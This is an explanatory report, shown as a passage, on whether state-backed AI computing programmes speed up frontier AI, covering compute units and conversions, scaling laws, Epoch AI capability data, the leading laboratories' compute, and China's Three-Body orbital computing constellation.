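# State-backed AI computing programmes, the race narrative, and the evidence on frontier capability

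## What a state-backed computing programme is, and how to judge its effect

A state-backed computing programme is a plan to build or buy computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) that a government owns, pays for, subsidises or politically sponsors. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index last updated in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists 185 government-backed AI projects. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The hardware ranges from 112 chips in a computing centre in Montpellier to the satellites of China's orbital computing constellation.

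Journalists and officials often present such announcements as moves in a race. The *race narrative* is the account of AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. The term is neutral about whether the account is correct. Anyone who cites a computing programme as evidence for the narrative makes a checkable assumption that the programme brings *frontier* AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) sooner than it would otherwise come.

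Whether state programmes speed up frontier AI bears on whether states should agree limits on its development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, bases his proposals for international institutions on computing power because it is physical, expensive and hard to hide. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has at least six manufacturers. He assumes that more computing power will keep producing more capable models, and concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if it did not. If state programmes do speed up the frontier, the case for agreed limits is stronger. If they do not, the race narrative rests partly on announcements, and a government that responds to a rival's programme may be responding to an announcement rather than a gain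 in capability. There would still be a case for limits, because private companies build at great speed without government direction, but it would be a different one.

### Units and conversions

*Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI systems, or the hardware that supplies it. Its smallest unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives 10²⁶ FLOP as the usual threshold for extra regulatory scrutiny. Announcements of machines tend to give their speed in larger units: TOPS (10¹² operations per second), POPS (10¹⁵) and exaflops (10¹⁸).

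These figures mean little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits a machine uses to hold each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact but lets a chip work faster. Traditional supercomputing uses 64 bits, while AI training moved from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s and has since begun to move to 8. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compares Japan's Fugaku with Microsoft's Eagle. On the 64-bit test used for the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, they run at similar speeds, 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 5.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At 8 bits, Eagle is almost seven times as fast as Fugaku, because Fugaku has no chips designed for low precision. Reports on Chinese machines often omit the precision. One exaflop is about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 16 bits but about 500 at 8 bits, so a machine can appear twice as large as it is if readers take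 an 8-bit figure for a 16-bit one.

The H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is also used as a unit of computing power. A quantity of computing power in H100-equivalents is the number of H100s that would supply it at the same precision. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates this number by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

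Take Colossus, the machine in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI ran with 200,000 H100 and H200 chips in March 2025. Each chip performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits, which gives the speed:

200,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

For the power, Pilz and colleagues multiply the chip's maximum draw (700 watts for an H100) by the number of chips, then by 2.03 for the rest of the servers and the network, then by 1.10 for cooling and power conversion:

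200,000 × 700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 310 megawatts

No machine trains a model at its peak speed. At 40 per cent of peak, the rate Pilz and colleagues assume, Colossus would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

Computing power can be estimated less reliably from megawatts than from chips. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts to estimated H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts, or 103,000 H100-equivalents, at the end of 2023, and 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at the end of 2025. That is about 500 H100-equivalents per megawatt in 2023 and about 900 in 2025, because newer chips do more work per watt. Someone who knows only a data centre's planned megawatts has to guess which chips will be installed, and when.

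Even a correct conversion gives only theoretical speed. AMD's MI300X chip has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, yet analysts at SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training, which Pilz and colleagues attribute to software. Nvidia's H20 has a seventh of the H100's theoretical speed but nearly matches it on some tasks that involve running trained models, because its memory is fast.

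### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute for three main purposes. *Training* makes a model. *Experiments* test research ideas, often at small scale, before anyone commits to a full run. *Inference* runs finished models for users. The final training run takes a modest share of the total, though public discussion focuses on it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went into final runs. It puts the share at 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. These are shares of spending, with wide margins of error. The shares of actual computation may differ, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.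 The figures also exclude inference, which Epoch AI estimates took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

A state-backed computer could help a frontier developer without hosting a well-known training run. It could run the developer's experiments, or serve its users, which would free the developer's own chips for research. A data centre can also be full of AI work that contributes nothing to the next frontier model.

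### Four degrees of state backing

*State-owned* machines belong to a government body or a public university. Frontier and El Capitan, at two US Department of Energy laboratories, cost about $600 million each. A *subsidised* project belongs to a company, and a government pays part of the cost. In South Korea, SK Telecom bought the Nvidia chips for its A.X K1 model itself, while the science ministry supported the work with grants. *Private but politically sponsored* projects are privately funded, and a government endorses them. The best known is Stargate, OpenAI's plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years, which its backers announced at the White House. A government can also *buy foreign capacity with state money*. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement sponsors a $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" of more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and Oracle, an American company, operates it.

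These categories overlap. The 112 chips in Montpellier belong to a French state programme, but AMD designed them and Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the system around them. CNAS finds that more than three-fifths of the projects in its index have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company.

The degree of state backing matters most in judging what would have happened without the government. A national laboratory's supercomputer would probably not exist, while companies might well have built a politically sponsored data centre anyway, perhaps somewhere else or a little later. Governments also have different motives for these programmes. CNAS lists security, economic growth, language and culture, and independence from foreign suppliers. A government can achieve any of these with a machine that never comes near the frontier, so a programme that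 did not bring frontier AI forward has not necessarily failed.

### Who owns the world's AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues made the broadest public attempt to find out who owns AI supercomputers. They define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus that, when it started up, was at least 1 per cent as fast as the fastest one at the time. They searched the web in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to extract machine names from the results, added systems from the Top500 list and other compilations, and checked the entries by hand. They kept 470 of the 825 entries for the ownership analysis, leaving out planned systems, probable duplicates and doubtful cases. They class an owner as private if it is a company and as public if it is a government body or university. They class a machine as mixed if it has both kinds of owner, or if it is a private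 project that got more than 25 per cent of its funding from a government.

Between 2019 and March 2025, companies' share of total computing power rose from less than 40 per cent to about 80 per cent, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. The speed of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public machines. As a result, by 2025 El Capitan, the fastest known public machine, was 22 per cent as fast as Colossus. About 75 per cent of total computing power was located in the United States and about 15 per cent in China.

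The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing, including 43 per cent of Meta's chips, under 4 per cent of Google's own TPUs and none of Apple's chips. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the gaps probably make the public share look too large, which strengthens the main finding. The categories are a bigger problem for anyone interested in state backing, because the 80 per cent private share can include a good deal of government involvement. Political sponsorship does not affect how a system is classified, nor does a subsidy below a quarter of its cost. In a later table, Epoch AI labels Stargate's campus in Abilene, Texas, as private and the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi as public/private.

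Epoch AI has since retired this dataset and now works from chip sales. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 to five American companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. By Epoch AI's count, their share was 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, a figure that leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. This figure does not replace the 15 per cent reported by Pilz and colleagues, because they counted machines by location in a partial sample. The newer data do not separate public from private owners, but they imply that all owners outside the five companies, including governments, together hold less than 30 per cent.

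### From announcement to earlier capability

A programme brings frontier AI forward directly only if each of five links holds:

1. The government or its partners committed the money.
2. They built the machines.
3. People used the machines.
4. Developers used them to make frontier models.
5. Those models came earlier than they would have without the programme.

Budget laws, signed contracts and payment records show that money has been approved, committed or spent, but headline totals do not. CNAS warns that its own investment figures mix announced roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because its sources often don't distinguish them.

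Satellite images, grid connections, chip deliveries and test results provide proof of construction. The gap between planned and built capacity can be very large. In the data of Pilz and colleagues, systems in operation held about 830,000 H100 and H200 chips, and planned systems accounted for another 920,000 H100s. Because of this gap, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which an investment firm publishes, sorts Nvidia's chips into deployed, installing and announced.

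Evidence of use is scarcer, because ownership data and photographs do not show it. It has to come from the operator's records of jobs and customers, or from a figure for *utilisation*, the share of installed capacity that is doing work. Some owners build clusters for purposes unrelated to AI. Others leave out the fast networking that large training runs need, though Pilz and colleagues note that an owner can add it later for roughly 10 to 20 per cent of the machine's cost.

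To show that a machine's work served frontier models, one would want the developer to name the machine, but developers seldom do. For the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025, Pilz and colleagues found a plausible machine for about half and official confirmation for only a third. The only publicly owned machine among the matches they name is Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy, which the French company Mistral "likely used" for its Mistral Large model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI computing power is probably used outside frontier labs, so it would also be wrong to presume that AI machines generally serve frontier models.

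The last link is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the programme. A developer who trains on a state's machine might otherwise have rented the same capacity from a cloud company. Chips are scarce, so the government's chips might otherwise have gone to another buyer, perhaps one closer to the frontier, in which case the programme would have slowed progress there. *Algorithmic efficiency*, the capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute, also improves for other reasons, and it is easy to mistake those gains for the programme's effect. The best evidence would be a developer's internal records of a training run delayed by a shortage of machines, or a sudden gain or loss of capacity unrelated to how well the developer was already doing.

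Where such evidence is missing, a programme's size still gives a rough upper limit on its effect. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, 10% more capacity puts a developer about 25 days ahead of where it would otherwise be, if capability rises as soon as compute is added. The Abu Dhabi cloud has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had received all of it at the end of 2025, it would have gained less than two days by the same calculation.

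## What more computing power has bought the leading AI companies

Private companies have supplied most of the computing power behind frontier models, so their record is the baseline for judging any state programme. More compute has kept improving their models, though the gains shrink as the models grow. Since 2024, much of the improvement has come from new ways of using compute, and the size of the final training run has become a poor guide to a model's quality.

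### The original scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts, and falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Scaling laws are formulas for how the loss falls as developers add compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, published the first influential ones for language models, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, corrected them. Both papers are dated, because no frontier developer now relies on next-token prediction alone, but their formulas still show why returns to compute diminish.

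Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The loss cannot fall below the constant 1.69, because what people write next is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little text.

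Both remedies cost compute:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 72.7 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

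Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. They showed it with Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which beat Gopher on most tests for about the same compute because it had learned from nearly five times as much text. Starting from Chinchilla and following their advice, the equation gives these losses:

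| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 |

Each doubling of compute removes about a tenth of the loss above the floor. Over three successive tenfold increases, the last lowers the loss half as much as the first and takes a hundred times as much compute. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later refitted the equation and got different constants, but with theirs a doubling still removes only 11 or 12 per cent of the loss above the floor.

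### From loss to capability

A small fall in loss may matter a great deal to users or hardly at all. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to what people want to know, but the best models soon score near 100 per cent on each of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a way to join many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model gives every AI model an ability, and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fits them all at once from overlapping results:

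expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The method can compare a model from 2022 with one from 2026 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies this method to current data. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When the index began, a difference of five points corresponded to about a doubling of this time horizon.

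The index shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, do so more. Scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the data. A leading score does not mean that a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the two models at the top of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on real tasks from its own work.

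The index allows a rough estimate of how much capability increases with model size. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, all trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so their training compute differs roughly in proportion to their parameters. In Epoch AI's data, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 115.4, the 70-billion model 125.5 and the 405-billion model 129.0. Each doubling of compute added about 3.2 points between the first two models and about 1.4 between the second and third. The intervals around the two larger models' scores overlap, and the 1.4 figure is probably low because Meta trained all three models on the same amount of text, which the scaling laws advise against.

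Scaling up pre-training continued to improve models. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models from the same year and used it to predict the performance of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and which had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored on the trend or slightly above it. By then, however, developers had found cheaper ways to raise scores by the same amount.

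### Reinforcement learning and compute spent at inference

*Pre-training* is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Post-training* then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that until 2024 developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they learned to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The resulting *reasoning models* write out long intermediate steps before answering.

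The gains were large for the compute involved. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same base as its V3 model, which scores 133.1 on the ECI. R1, released less than a month after V3, scores 139.7. Moonshot, another Chinese company, raised its Kimi K2 from 140.6 to 146.1 with similar extra training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* assumes that this training took between 1 and 100 per cent of the compute already used for Kimi K2. At the rate of improvement between the two largest Llama 3.1 models, a developer would need roughly sixteen times the compute to gain as much from size alone.

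Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu assume in their cost estimates that pre-training runs at 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 per cent. A given number of operations therefore takes more chips than it used to.

Reasoning models also gave developers a second way to increase capability, by spending more compute on each answer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that do this. The Pro version of o3 scores 0.4 points above the ordinary one, and the Pro version of GPT-5 scores 0.3 points above. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, the difference is 3.0 points. These differences are small beside the margins of error, and the gain per unit of extra compute cannot be calculated without knowing how much more a Pro answer uses.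 A developer pays for training once, but pays for the extra inference with every question.

Peak operations per second are a weaker measure of capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), as Nvidia's H20 chip shows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Growth in training runs and in measured capability

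Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. But most models that led on capability in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release in March 2023 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth over that period would have meant more than fifty times. The very largest runs often produced models that were competitive but not leading. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, about 25 times the compute used for GPT-4. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it scored slightly below OpenAI's o3-pro.

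Capability nevertheless rose faster. Of the 149 models Epoch AI examined from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 set a new record on the ECI. Epoch fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 records, and the fit was best when the lines met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its date or size. The 90 per cent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later pace could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The analysis did not test whether a smooth exponential curve would fit as well as two lines.

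Epoch AI's later study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight kinds of curve on four measures by how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from using one line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in law or management may not have sped up as much.

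Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The pace roughly doubled while the best models' final training runs grew slowly and the companies' total compute grew very fast. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Whether compute explains the faster pace depends on how OpenAI used the part that went into neither final training runs nor serving users. GPT-5 gives some indication of that use.

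### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each new generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released half a year earlier. GPT-5 was still clearly the better model, scoring 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against GPT-4.5's 137.6.

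Epoch AI attributes this to the returns to post-training. New reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and keep the same performance. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold figure is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark, but a saving close to that size leaves a lot of room to beat GPT-4.5 for less money.

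According to Epoch AI, OpenAI lacked the time and compute to build a still better model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Scaling up post-training takes carefully designed problems, which people have to write or collect, and many experiments, which cost more on a large model because each attempt at a problem takes longer to run. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as a disaster.

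A rival explanation is that OpenAI wanted a smaller model because it would be cheaper to run for hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI accepts that this may have played a part but points out that OpenAI could have got a cheap model by *distillation*, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Distillation also makes the comparison harder, because it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count towards the small model's total.

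GPT-5 is good evidence against judging progress by the size of the final training run, but much weaker evidence against the value of compute, because OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports that the final run stayed small partly because OpenAI was short of compute for experiments.

Epoch AI also expected the exception to be short-lived. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. Further growth would then require more training compute overall. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless good training data or suitable problems ran short.

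### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

The compute saved by reasoning methods is one example of algorithmic efficiency, and estimates of how fast that efficiency improves overall differ enormously. The usual starting point is a study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold improvement a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures capability by benchmark scores instead of loss and reports results consistent with earlier work. In December 2025, Aaron Scher estimated a 16-fold to 60-fold improvement a year, in what he called a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. Scher is on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI.

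Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues counted only improvements in pre-training. Scher looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and asked how little compute any developer had needed to match a capability level that somebody had already reached. His rate therefore also includes post-training and whatever the followers learned from the leaders, by distillation or by reading their papers. It measures how fast the compute needed to catch up falls, which is weak evidence of how fast the frontier advances.

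Epoch AI's data show that the training compute needed to catch up falls quickly. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 125.3. Kimi K2, from July 2025, took almost exactly the same compute and scores 140.6, about 15 points higher. The frontier itself was rising about as fast over those 13 months. OpenAI's o4-mini, from April 2025, scores 20 points above GPT-4, though Epoch AI thinks it probably took no more than 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what GPT-4 took.

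Comparisons between companies can also mislead. The reasoning version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores within a point of Grok 4, which came out four months earlier and took over 100 times as much. General improvements in methods over four months don't explain a gap that large. Moonshot's skill, what it learned from other companies' models, and tuning to benchmarks may each explain part of it. The compute figure for Grok 4 is also a guess between a high and a low estimate.

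Gundlach and colleagues (2025), one of whom also co-wrote the 2024 study, raised a more basic problem with the estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year. Those estimates imply a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The group tested the main innovations one at a time in small models, added estimates from other papers for the rest, and could account for less than a hundredfold. Most of the remaining gain came from the transformer, the design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, from modest in small models to enormous in large ones.

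If that is right, nobody can neatly separate the progress due to compute from the progress due to ideas, because some ideas help only developers with enough compute. A university or government with a modest machine would gain much less from the same published methods than OpenAI does. But the finding rests heavily on one innovation. Gundlach and colleagues found that many of the others they tested depended little on scale, so the finding may not hold for the improvements developers are making now.

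### Compute for experiments

Developers find better methods largely by experiment, and more compute lets them test more ideas on models closer to full size. Testing near full size matters most if a method's gains depend on scale, since a method that looks useless in a small model may be the best one in a large model.

The companies' budgets suggest that they believe this. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes most of the company's compute that year as going to experiments. But Epoch AI calculated the figure for experiments by taking OpenAI's total spending from press reports and subtracting its own estimates for the models OpenAI released. The figure therefore also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that were never released.

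The progress of companies with far less compute weighs against the idea. Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the frontier can see what worked for others and skip much of the experimenting, so it should put a larger share of its research compute into final runs. MiniMax had the largest share of the three companies they studied, which fits this prediction and also Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to distil it. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls by almost half, to about 12 per cent, without one family of video models. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they cannot settle the matter.

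Even if followers can copy methods with little compute, someone has to discover those methods first, and that may require experiments at the frontier. Testing this directly would require a company whose compute for experiments changed suddenly while its staff and knowledge stayed the same. But money, researchers and chips have all grown together, so any of them could explain the faster progress.

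AI systems have begun to do some of the research, so compute can partly replace researchers. METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to a summary by Globaia. METR added that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. If the estimate is roughly right, compute for running models will matter more to research than the older division between experiments and inference suggests.

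### The frontier laboratories' share of the world's compute

Five companies or divisions do most frontier AI work, but together they probably use less than half of the AI computing power running worldwide. Buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. It puts OpenAI's share of the running total at 10 to 15 per cent and is also the source of the estimate for all five.

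Epoch AI's more careful estimates from September 2026 make it possible to set each laboratory's compute beside the best score it had reached by the end of 2025:

| Laboratory | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | Best model by then | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 |
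| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 |
| xAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4 | 146.9 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 per cent of the running total if installation takes one quarter and 51 per cent if it takes two, so the share is probably less than half.

Among the first three laboratories, more compute went with higher capability. Meta breaks the pattern, with more compute than xAI but a score 14 points lower. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta because its model dates from April 2025, before the company reorganised its AI work and committed more chips to it. Its next major model, Muse Spark, scored 152.6 a year later. Even so, Meta owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips throughout, and for some time this did not put it at the frontier. Anthropic took the lead on the index in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, although it had about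 two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

Most of the remaining chips do ordinary commercial work. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Other chips run open-weight models or generate images and video. Epoch AI also mentions biology and robotics as uses.

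A country's total computing power is therefore a poor predictor of frontier progress. Another million chips used to select advertisements would raise the American total without helping to develop any frontier model, while giving OpenAI that many at the end of 2025 would have increased its compute by more than half. Ownership is also a weak guide, because owners can rent out their chips. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which was then ahead of xAI.

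Who runs a new machine matters more than which country it is in, but national totals may become more informative once the world's supply of computing power limits how fast the leading companies can grow. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than that supply. If the two had a fifth of the world's compute and quadrupled their holdings each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry made chips and built data centres. Fourfold annual growth would then require spending on chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, to more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts speeding up economic growth dramatically.

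### What a doubling of compute buys

A developer whose compute quadruples every year doubles it every six months. Doubling OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would therefore have put the company about half a year ahead of schedule. The frontier rises 14 points a year on the ECI, so half a year is worth about 7 points. This estimate is close to an upper limit because it attributes the frontier's entire rise to compute, including gains from discoveries researchers would have made on the machines they already had.

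Doubling computing power yields less when the increase goes only into a larger model. The two steps up in model size in the Llama 3.1 family added 1.4 and 3.2 points per doubling, equal to about five to twelve weeks of frontier progress at the recent rate. A developer who uses the new compute for reinforcement learning or experiments may do better, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5, but there is no public figure for how much better.

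A developer may also use none of its new computing power for research. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the number of tokens the world's machines could generate was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. With customers waiting, a company can use a whole new data centre to answer their questions. This brings in revenue that may pay for research later, but it delays any effect on frontier capability.

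Doubling its compute moves a developer forward once, but the advantage doesn't last, because a rival growing at the same rate has as much compute six months later. More compute also doesn't supply the training problems that reinforcement learning needs or the judgement to choose good experiments. Meta's experience in 2025 suggests that a company can lose a lot without them.

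## China's orbital computing constellation and the American response

On 14 May 2025, a Long March 2D rocket launched the first 12 satellites of the Three-Body Computing Constellation from Jiuquan in north-west China. They carry AI processors alongside their scientific and Earth-observation instruments, so they can analyse data in orbit and send down only the results. Together, they have about as much computing power as two or three of Nvidia's H100 chips. Live Science's *China is building a constellation of AI supercomputers in space* (2025) was typical of the first coverage abroad. By 2026, American officials and investors were promoting orbital data centres as a way to win the AI race.

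### The lab, the company and the state

Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, leads the project. The lab's director, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba Cloud. *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (汪 and 盛, 2026), a report for a provincial news site, describes the lab as a non-profit that Zhejiang province put its full resources into creating. The lab does not build satellites itself and claims not to compete with companies. It began planning the constellation in 2023 and formally approved it in July 2024, according to 新浪网's *建在太空的人工智能基础设施* (2026), an account of a talk by the project's chief engineer, Li Chao.

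ADA Space, a Chengdu start-up also known as Guoxing Aerospace, developed the satellites. Zhao writes in *From Earth to orbit*, an article for the state broadcaster CGTN, that ADA Space provided the satellite platform and the lab provided the onboard computers and communication modules. State support has reached the company largely through finance. The newsletter China in Space reports in *China's Space Enterprises Quietly Lead in-Space AI Compute Capabilities* that the Sichuan branch of the Bank of China granted ADA Space a 5 billion yuan (about $730 million) line of support in October 2025. Two other state-owned institutions, China Construction Bank and China Investment Corporation, also supported the company. In early 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology agreed to promote the constellation to small and medium-sized businesses.

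The constellation therefore combines public and commercial work. A public body leads it and designs the computing, and ADA Space, a company with access to state credit, builds the satellites. The 5 billion yuan is the company's credit limit, so it does not show how much the company has spent.

### Tests in orbit

According to the developers' published specifications, each satellite performs up to 744 trillion operations per second (TOPS), the 12 together perform 5 quadrillion (5 POPS), and laser links carry up to 100 gigabits per second between them. Li Chao says a satellite could run a model with as many as 140 billion parameters, but the largest models whose size the lab has announced have 8 billion.

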